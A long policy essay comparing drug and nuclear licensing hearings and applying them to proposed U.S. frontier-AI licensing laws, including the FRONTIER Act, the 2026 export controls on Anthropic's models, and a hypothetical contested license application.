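A year after the mifepristone ruling, the Supreme Court allowed retailers to challenge the FDA's rejection of R. J. Reynolds Vapor's application to keep selling its Vuse Alto e-cigarettes. The company had brought the challenge together with a Texas vape shop and a Mississippi association of gas stations and convenience stores. The FDA argued that only the manufacturer had a right to sue. At oral argument, its lawyer pointed out that the agency does not notify retailers when it rejects an application, the ABA Journal reported.

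In *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that retailers could challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize tobacco products they wanted to sell. The tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" by such a refusal seek judicial review, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that Congress would have said "applicant" if it had meant only the applicant. The retailers qualified because they lost the chance to profit from selling the products. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the Court should have looked more closely at whom Congress meant to protect.

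The two statutes give the following people a specific right of appeal:

| FDA decision | Drugs | New tobacco products |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses permission | The applicant | Any person adversely affected |
| Withdraws permission | The applicant | The holder of the application |
| Grants permission | Nobody | Nobody |

A pharmacy chain that hoped to sell Hetlioz for jet lag could not appeal under the drug statute, even though its lost sales would resemble the vape shops'. The tobacco statute lets more people sue, but it adds only people who want the product on the market. A health group that opposes a new e-cigarette would still have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and show its own injury, as the mifepristone doctors tried to do.

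### Should approvals be easier to contest?

Defenders of the closed system can point to the cost of drug development. A company may spend years on trials, and a rival that could read its application would learn which methods worked without paying for the research. Delay also harms patients. If a drug works, people go without it during the hearings, and some may have no other treatment.

Defenders can also argue that the FDA already represents the public. Its reviewers can see the confidential data and are trained to reanalyze it, which few intervenors could match. The history of citizen petitions strengthens this argument, since brand-name companies used a procedure meant for ordinary citizens against cheaper drugs. These companies would have an even stronger incentive to intervene if doing so could delay a rival's approval.

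But the FDA can also approve a drug too readily, as most of its advisers thought it did with Aduhelm. Only a refusal can lead to a hearing, so the risk of a legal fight pushes the agency towards approval. Its view of the public interest can change with its leaders, as the disputes over mifepristone and advisory committees show.

Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to catch. The FDA rejects most unsuccessful petitions for lack of evidence, but much of the best evidence about a new drug is in the file that petitioners cannot see. A regulator can publish some trial results and still protect a manufacturing process. The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports on many drugs after deciding on them, with commercially confidential details removed, and companies still seek its approval.

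Schmitt and Malecha want the FDA to resolve more of these disputes itself because they doubt that generalist judges should second-guess its science. They suggest additional internal review for complex petitions and consider using administrative judges, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the patent office do. These changes would give petitioners a more serious answer and courts a better record to review.

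The FDA could also hold hearings after approval for petitioners who identify a specific error in its published reviews. Patients could use the drug in the meantime, so a rival would gain little from filing a weak objection. But the company would have less reason to hurry, and patients could keep taking an ineffective drug for years, as they did with Makena.

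## Hearings and appeals in proposals to license AI

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, so there is no licensing decision for developers or their critics to challenge. Bills in Congress would change this, with requirements ranging from a test that companies must take to a permit they would need before starting work.

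### The voluntary framework

Before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, some officials compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design something much weaker. Developers can volunteer to:

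- ask whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered. A developer that disagrees cannot appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government. The developer can also ignore the designation and release the model anyway, so it has little to appeal. Courts normally review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences.

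The order adds that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license. The clause does not ban licensing. Congress can still require a license, and agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department used one of those powers on June 12, when it told Anthropic to get an export license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models abroad or to foreign nationals, including the company's own employees in the United States. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department acted after learning of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models worldwide. On June 26 the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the license requirement for one of the models,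 and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether.

This came closer to licensing than anything in the executive order, but it gave the company fewer procedural rights than a drug maker has. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on hearings, licenses and court review. Negotiation ended the dispute faster than any hearing at the NRC or the FDA could have. But no independent judge tested the department's evidence, and customers who had lost access had no right to take part.

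### Bills and drafts in Congress

| Proposal | What it would do | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers submit powerful models for testing before release | Energy Department | Senate bill, introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | In two House committees since July 2026 |
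| "Kill switch" bill | Let the government order a model shut down in certain emergencies | Homeland Security Department | Announced in July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Give the government full access to powerful models before release | NSA | House bill, introduced in September 2026 |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Ban superintelligence and require permits for other advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | House bill, announced in September 2026 |
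| Senate draft | Let the government block the release of unsafe models | Under negotiation | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

Any of these bills not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The sponsors may have a better chance then, because Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress that month, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

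The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing for any developer whose systems cross a set level of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If developers have to take the test but not pass it, a bad result would not stop a release, and the developer would have no refusal to contest.

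The American AI Security Act raises the same issue. According to Mills, the NSA would evaluate under the act whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The act's drafters would need to settle what happens after an unfavorable evaluation before they could decide what a hearing should be about.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a power that applies only in an emergency. Holding a hearing first could delay an order until it was too late to prevent the harm, so a developer would mainly need a quick hearing afterwards.

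Of these proposals, the Ban Superintelligence Act most resembles reactor licensing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. As announced, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules. During the pause, a developer could challenge only the law itself, because there would be no permits to apply for and so no permit decisions to appeal.

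*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that once permits were available, the new department would have complete access to a developer's data centers and other infrastructure, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

The ban would also produce disputes, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether a particular model fits the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the term to include a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. With a permanent ban and prison terms at stake, a developer would have a strong case for an evidentiary hearing.

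The Senate draft may instead send disputes to court. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on September 11 that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If the company had no hearing first, the judge would normally review a record the government had assembled largely by itself.

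Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no bill text had appeared by mid-September. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

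Advocacy groups asked the Senate for tougher rules during those talks. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. They did not ask for a right to contest a model's release.

### Forty-five days under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets out its hearing procedure step by step. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and does not require advance approval for them. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but the government could not refuse a registration on the grounds that it thinks a model is unsafe.

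Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains its main power to stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

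The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close. If the developer then used all the time available, the case would run like this:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once.
- **Day 10:** The developer requests a hearing on the last possible day.
- **Day 40:** The Secretary must have held the hearing and ruled.
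- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

Under this timetable, if the developer requests a hearing and the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another without materially different facts. The FDA faced no such consequence when it took years to deal with Vanda's request. The drawback is that a dangerous model could return to use because the Commerce Department was short of staff.

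The Secretary would also have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, whereas an applicant for a reactor license or a drug approval has to prove its case. That seems right for a power to stop something that is otherwise legal. But the Secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and make the final determination. In the Makena case, the FDA separated the officials who argued the case from those who judged it. The bill does not provide for this separation or give the developer a right to question witnesses.

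Classified evidence could also lead to disputes. The Secretary would have to give the developer "all information" used to justify the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified material, although it provides for a classified annex in reports to Congress. The drafters may have assumed that other secrecy laws would apply, but they could avoid a dispute by adding a procedure like the NRC's for lawyers and experts with security clearances to see it.

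A developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The developer could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order would stay in force unless a court suspended it, and a court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, the developer could lose more than six weeks of business without a court ever deciding whether the order complied with the statute. Allowing a short period of court review after an order lapses would fix this without slowing the government in an emergency.

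### Outsiders and redacted reports

A person worried about a model could confidentially report a safety incident to the Commerce Department. The department would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from the public. Nobody outside the government could demand a suspension, or a hearing on the Secretary's refusal to order one.

A resident who sued to make the Secretary suspend a model would probably fail, because courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Supreme Court held this in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners facing lethal injection wanted the FDA to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions.

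Someone harmed by a suspension might have a better chance of challenging it. The bill does not say that only the developer can challenge a final order, so a business that depended on the model could argue, as the vape shops did, that the order had cost it money.

State attorneys general would have the strongest role outside the federal government. They could receive incident reports and independent assessments of the biggest developers, and could sue for penalties. Developers could withhold trade secrets, security details and some other information from the published assessments, but would have to describe and justify what they left out. If an attorney general objected that a developer had removed too much, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review the redaction. Members of the public could read the justification but could not request a review.

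The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new audit or approval obligations on developers related to catastrophic risk. A New York bill provides for license fees, an advisory council and penalties for advanced AI systems. A state license of that kind would probably conflict with the FRONTIER Act if it required developers to show that their models did not pose a catastrophic risk.

### What section 558 would add

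If Congress leaves out part of the procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act supplies minimum requirements. Section 558 covers licenses, which the Act defines to include permits, approvals and registrations. The section would matter most under a law like the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a developer would need a permit to work.

Section 558 requires an agency to decide on a license application within a reasonable time, with due regard for everyone the decision affects. It does not create a right to a trial-type hearing, which depends on the wording of the licensing statute.

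A developer that already had a permit would have more protection. Before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the permit, the agency would normally have to describe the problem in writing and give the developer a chance to comply. It could skip these steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety required faster action. An agency worried about a dangerous model would almost certainly rely on the safety exception, so these steps would probably give developers little protection in the cases that matter most.

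The table compares the executive order and the FRONTIER Act with what would happen under a licensing law that required a permit but left the other points open.

| | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act | Permit law with no further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs permission | Nothing | Nothing in advance | Whatever the law lists |
| Who decides | NSA director, on which models are covered | Commerce Secretary, on suspensions | The agency the law names |
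| Deadline | Up to 30 days of early access | 30 days to hold a hearing and rule | A reasonable time |
| Developer's hearing | None | Yes, on a provisional order | No trial-type hearing, but a brief explanation of a refusal |
| Outsiders | No right to take part | Can report incidents | Can ask to be heard if this does not disrupt the agency's work |
| Secret information | Confidentiality terms for the government's access | Redactions with reasons | Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act |
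| Court | None named | Federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | Usually a federal trial court |

If a proposal to license AI does not provide for hearings or appeals, outsiders would have no right to intervene in the permit decision, but they could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act without first becoming parties. Texas, by contrast, had to be a party to the licensing proceeding to challenge a nuclear license under the Hobbs Act. Outsiders would still need standing to sue, which the doctors who challenged the FDA's regulation of mifepristone lacked.

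The NSA might have even fewer duties. The Act's formal hearing requirements do not apply to military functions. The agency is part of the Defense Department and could argue that testing models for weapons risks is a military function. If the sponsors of the American AI Security Act want a formal hearing, they should say explicitly that the exception does not apply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, section 558 would mainly protect auditors. The biggest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", which the Commerce Department would license, to assess their safety practices at least every six months. The department would have to revoke an auditor's license if the auditor lost its independence or failed to follow its own plan, among other grounds. The bill provides no hearing before revocation, so an auditor would have to rely on section 558 for notice and a chance to correct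 the problem.

### Proposals from researchers

Researchers suggested licensing AI models well before these bills. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, ways to enforce them, and reports to regulators. They considered licensing as one form of enforcement, suited to the most dangerous activities. The public would participate mainly before licensing decisions, when government, industry, academics and civil society developed the standards together.

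Setting a general standard would resemble NRC rulemaking more than a contested hearing. It is an efficient way to settle questions common to all models, but someone would still have to check each application, because the standard cannot show whether a developer tested a particular model honestly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, drew on the FDA's example in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that developers have to prove their models safe at several approval points, and that regulators examine the evidence directly. It also recommended giving independent evaluators and civil society groups access to models. This access would let critics gather their own evidence, which would address the main weakness of the FDA's citizen petitions.

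*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, emphasized how much information drug approval produces. Companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and the results help doctors as well as regulators. A closed review of AI licenses would lose much of that benefit. Even if outsiders could not contest a license, publishing the test results would help customers decide whether to trust the model.

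Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, was more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI poorly if regulators applied it simplistically. The product is hard to define when many companies can modify or build on a model, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms. They recommended learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. These problems also affect hearings, because a developer and a regulator can argue indefinitely over a standard that neither can measure.

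Two documents from 2026 deal more with inspections and deadlines than with hearings. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in November, would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and put independent examiners inside companies. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, these examiners could notice a problem that never appeared in an application. A government inspector cannot replace an intervenor who distrusts the government, but the two could help each other if the inspectors' findings were public.

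The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute pointed out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the center's staffing. A developer would have little need for a hearing under this proposal, because it could wait for the deadline to pass.

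### Capture and established companies

Critics of licensing worry that it would help the companies it is meant to control. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the industry further. If everyone then relied on a few models, a flaw in one would affect many products at once. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who supports open AI development, expressed concern in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would give too much power to a few governments and companies.

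Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, could happen even without corruption. AI regulators would depend on a handful of developers for technical information and might hire many of their experts from those companies. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger even though they supported regulation. If only developers could appeal, the risk of lawsuits would add to the pressure to approve applications, as it does at the FDA.

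Letting outsiders contest approvals would create pressure in the other direction, but established companies could use that right too, as brand-name drug makers used citizen petitions against generics. A leading AI company could object to a rival's model on safety grounds, and would have the computers and researchers to make its case convincing. A licensing law could reduce the incentive by barring competitors from delaying a release unless they showed a serious danger.

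Slow decisions would favor established companies even if nobody abused the process. Under section 558, a company that applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity can continue that activity until the agency decides. The Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City ran for about five years after its original license expired in 2013 because its owner had applied early enough. An AI company with an expiring permit could likewise keep operating, while a new competitor would have to wait for its first permit.

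To spare smaller companies, the FRONTIER Act makes its duties depend on company size. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The emergency power has no such threshold, so a small company that trained a sufficiently large model could face the same suspension as the largest companies. It would have ten days to request a hearing and probably far fewer lawyers to prepare for it.

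## Applying the two procedures to a frontier AI model

No agency has put an AI model through a nuclear or drug licensing procedure, so the application described here is hypothetical, and what happens to it is inferred from the two sets of rules.

Suppose Congress bans the release of frontier models without a license. A developer finishes training a model and applies at once to offer it over the internet from its own data centers. To get the license, the developer must show that the model, with its safeguards on, completes no more than 10 of 100 standard cyberattack tasks. The developer reports that the model completed three, and the regulator's staff are inclined to approve the application.

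But the developer stopped every attempt after an hour. An attacker could leave the model running for a day, and it would then complete 25 tasks. The staff have not noticed this problem, but a security researcher in Ohio suspects it because the developer's previous model did far better in her own tests when she gave it more time.

### The same mistake under both procedures

Under the nuclear rules, the researcher would have to establish standing, which would be difficult, and then submit a contention. She might write:

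> The application understates the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks because the developer stopped each attempt after one hour. In the attached tests, the developer's previous model completed four times as many tasks in 24 hours as in one. The new model would probably exceed the legal limit if the developer allowed 24 hours per attempt.

A licensing board would have good reason to admit this contention, because the researcher identifies a specific error in a result the agency must rely on and provides evidence. The developer would then carry the burden of proof, so if it refused to run a longer test, the board could rule against it. But the researcher could write the contention only if the public version of the application mentioned the one-hour limit.

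Under the drug rules, the staff would approve the model and nobody could demand a hearing. The researcher would not have seen the application. She could petition the agency after the release, but the FDA has taken almost three years on average to decide such petitions.

Suppose the staff make the opposite mistake and refuse a safe model. The developer could contest the refusal under either procedure. Under the drug rules, the agency's deadlines add up to 360 days, so the hearing would begin almost a year after the developer applied, even if the agency met every deadline. Most developers would probably change the product or run new tests instead, as drug companies do.

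### What a year means for a model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The NRC's target for most contested cases is one year. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times in a year, growing roughly tenfold. The target for the simplest cases is six months, in which the time horizon doubles about 1.7 times and roughly triples. The table applies the same arithmetic to the hypothetical application, using the timetable the NRC proposed in March 2026 for complex reactor cases and the FDA's formal deadlines.

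| Day | Step | Growth in the leading time horizon since day 0 |
|---:|---|---:|
| 60 | Nuclear: the researcher files her contention | 1.5 times |
| 127 | Nuclear: the board admits it | 2.2 times |
| 237 | Nuclear: the board decides the case | 4.5 times |
| 344 | Nuclear: the Commission decides an appeal | 9 times |
| 360 | Drug: a hearing on a refusal begins | 10 times |

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it after allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and it changed by less than 10 percent each time. That would mean growth of between 8 and 13 times a year.

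It is much less clear what a tenfold increase means in practice. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. It is also disputed whether the measure reflects ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reported that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model released at the end of a hearing may therefore be nowhere near ten times as useful, or as dangerous, as the one the board examined.

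Release dates support the same conclusion without relying on any benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. In between, it released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and had replaced it twice by November 9, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the invented developer released a model every 75 days, it would have three successors ready before the board ruled on day 237.

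An AI developer that applies with a finished model must wait for the ruling before releasing it, whereas a reactor company can build during a hearing. If the staff reviewed the application in 60 days and the ruling came on day 237, the hearing would delay the release by 177 days.

An AI regulator could avoid this problem by following the example of combined licenses for reactors, which fix the acceptance criteria before construction. It could set the tests and the limits while the developer was still training the model. The Ohio researcher could then object to the one-hour limit months before there were any results, and her objection would not delay the release. The later hearing would cover only whether the developer ran the agreed tests honestly and what the results were.

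This would work badly if the model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had planned to test for. The regulator would need to be able to add tests late, and the developer would complain, with some justification, that the rules had changed after it had spent the money.

A slow ruling still has some lasting value if it is about method. A finding that one-hour tests are too short would also apply to the developer's next three models. But a developer could make each contention moot by replacing its model every 75 days, much as Exelon did at Oyster Creek by making new promises. The law could prevent this by letting the board finish deciding any question that the new model also raised.

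### Who could object

The NRC's 50-mile presumption has no equivalent for an AI model. Living beside the data center doesn't increase anyone's risk of a cyberattack, and the researcher in Ohio faces the same risk as someone in Oregon. The agency might therefore have to turn everybody away if it required a greater risk than other people face, and it would have to admit everybody if it accepted any risk at all.

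Congress could instead list the groups that may intervene. For cyberattacks, these might be hospitals, banks, and power and water companies, whose systems attackers target. A list is quick to apply, but it would go out of date as models acquired new abilities. It would also leave out the researcher, who would have to persuade a listed group, such as a hospital, to raise her objection.

States could also intervene. The NRC already excuses a host state from proving standing, and states have lawyers who do not answer to the federal regulator. But every state has residents at risk, so all fifty would have an equal claim. Congress would probably have to make them file jointly. Most state attorneys general are elected, so some might contest a famous company's model for publicity.

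A publicly funded advocate would not have to prove standing, at least before the agency, because the law would make the advocate a party to every case. American states have decades of experience with this arrangement in electricity regulation. According to *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013), 33 states had created advocates for utility customers since the early 1970s. These offices are separate from the commissions that set electricity rates. They receive everything a utility files in a rate case, and they can call witnesses and appeal to state courts.

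A case from Illinois shows what such an office can add. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission for an 11 percent return on equity, the profit it could earn on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent, and the commission settled on 10.045 percent. It did not adopt the board's number, but it commented on the value of the board's approach.

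Fremeth and colleagues looked for a general effect of advocates in 1,349 rate cases from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with advocates allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower on average, which would cost a typical utility about $7.9 million in operating income. Utilities in those states were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a rate review in a given year. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities kept their costs down, or put off asking for increases, because they expected opposition. If AI developers reacted the same way, some would run longer and harder tests before applying, so an advocate could improve the evidence even without filing anything.

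The study is good evidence that an advocate can influence a regulator, but much weaker evidence that this improves the regulator's decisions. A lower return for the utility saves customers money this year but may hurt them later if the utility stops investing. Almost every customer also wants a lower bill, whereas some people want a powerful AI model kept off the market and others need it for their work. Congress would therefore have to decide which interest the advocate represents. Preventing severe harm seems the most natural choice, since the developer already has strong reason to argue for release.

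Money would also limit a federal AI advocate. A typical state utility advocate's office has a budget of $2 million and a staff of 15, according to a policy brief from Canada's Ivey Business School. A contested reactor case costs petitioners about $577,000, based on the NRC's estimates of their hours and labor costs. At that price, $2 million would pay for three cases a year, which might not cover the releases of a single leading AI company. The federal advocate would need a larger budget or would have to choose its cases, as utility advocates do by concentrating on the largest companies.

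Such offices can also disappear, although Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had dismantled one. The energy research organization RMI cites Georgia senators who say that budget cuts in 2008 eliminated their state's office. A recent bill to restore it failed. Legislators seem to value an advocate that outlasts them. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that governments controlled by Democrats were more likely to create such an office when they were less sure of winning the next election.

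Unlike the state offices, a federal advocate would have to appeal to federal courts, which require the party appealing to show an injury. The doctors who opposed mifepristone failed to meet this requirement. An office with no injury of its own might argue a case through the agency and then be unable to appeal. It would be safer for the law to let an affected state or hospital join the case and bring the appeal.

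### What an outsider could see

Safety tests contain information that a developer or regulator might want to withhold. For example, details of how the developer trained the model would help rivals, and a working method of getting past the safeguards would help attackers. The NRC handles similar material with protective orders and background checks, but people who want access need to know what to ask for.

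A public document can leave out much of the evidence behind it. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic while studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

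The deletions from the public assessment made it hard to settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment that it already had. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full version. The deleted material included the assessors' reasons for attributing most of the continuing speedup to AI, a judgment that mattered a great deal for the threshold. As a contention in a licensing hearing, Cotra's argument would have had expert support but lacked those reasons.

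METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A licensing law could require such a table with every application, so an outsider would at least know which documents to request.

In the invented case, the developer could safely publish the number of tasks, the time allowed, the tools the model had and the results, while keeping the attack tasks secret. The researcher needed only the time limit to find the flaw. If the flaw had been inside one of the secret tasks, she could not have found it, but a public advocate with the same right to see filings as the utility advocates might have.

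### Which changes need a new hearing

Two months after the release, the developer wants to change its model. If every change required a hearing, the developer would delay even repairs to the model's safeguards, but with no hearings on changes, it could get a license for a weak model and then turn that model into a strong one.

The hypothetical license first has to define the product it covers. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A license for the model alone would cover both, although they carry very different risks. The license should cover the model and its safeguards together, because the developer tested them together.

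It should also identify the exact version tested. When early testers of GPT-6.2 complained about its behavior, OpenAI suggested that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge. Product reviewers can try again, but a regulator in that position would have approved a different version from the one the public received.

The NRC lets reactor amendments with no significant hazard take effect before any hearing. A similar rule for AI might allow an update at once if new tests showed that it came no closer to a legal limit by any significant amount, added no new kind of dangerous ability and weakened no safeguard. Applied to the invented model, it would give results like these:

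| Change | Must it wait for a hearing? |
|---|---|
| Lower prices or better formatting | No. |
| Stronger safeguards | No. Waiting would leave the public less protected. |
| More training, after which the model completes 4 attack tasks, up from 3 | No, but the developer should publish the result. |
| More training, after which it completes 9 | Yes. The model is still legal, but most of the margin has gone. |
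| Weaker safeguards for approved security firms | Yes for the first such program. Firms that join later need only meet its conditions. |
| Letting the model work unattended for a week | Yes. The developer tested it for only an hour at a time. |

A developer could still reach 9 tasks in six steps of one task each, none of them significant. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each update with the last fully reviewed version rather than the previous update.

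### Switching off a model and recalling one

The export controls of June 2026 are the best evidence of how fast a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch. Within a day nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that access began to return on July 1.

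If a regulator can withdraw a model in hours, it can allow the release first and hear objections afterwards. In the invented case, the staff could grant a provisional license on day 60, with the contention still pending. To limit the danger in the meantime, the license could restrict the model to the conditions the developer had tested, which here means no more than an hour on any one task. The developer could sell the model but would still have a strong incentive to run the 24-hour test. Some risk would remain, because attackers might find a way around the time limit.

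A company that holds provisional permission gains from every delay, and this weakness kept Makena on sale for 49 months after its failed trial. A fixed expiry date would reverse that incentive. The regulator should be able to extend the date only when the delay was not the developer's fault.

A drug company can ask pharmacies to return their stock, but a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, can't withdraw the model. People who have downloaded the weights can copy them perfectly, run them in private and train the safeguards away, and an order to the developer would not affect those copies. A hearing held after the release could find that it was a mistake but could not undo it. The same was true of venting krypton from Three Mile Island. The case for holding a hearing beforehand is stronger for weights, because people can keep making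 and sharing copies, whereas krypton disperses once it is released.

Developers of open models would object that only they had to wait, and that the rule favored companies that don't release their model weights. The rule would have that effect. Developers could partly offset it by offering the model as a hosted service during the hearing, and those months of use would provide evidence about how people misuse it. But small developers may not be able to afford hosting, and a U.S. hearing would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

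The June order also supports holding a quick hearing after an emergency withdrawal. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no specific details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any such technique. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) identified one of those models as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

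A hearing officer could have tested that last claim within days by giving the same code to the other models. If the government had further reasons that it did not share, an officer with a security clearance could have examined those too, but the Commerce Department reviewed its own order instead.

### Three designs compared

Congress could give a hearing only to the developer, as the drug statute does. It could also admit outsiders who raise specific objections, as the NRC does. Or it could have a standing panel of experts examine each application in public, with a public advocate who sees the confidential file and can question the developer. This comparison assumes that the developer can't release the model until the required process is complete.

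| | Developer only | Outsiders with specific objections | Expert panel and public advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No delay to approvals. Contesting a refusal could take a year or more. | Six months to a year for a contested model. | Perhaps two or three months, if both work during the staff's review. |
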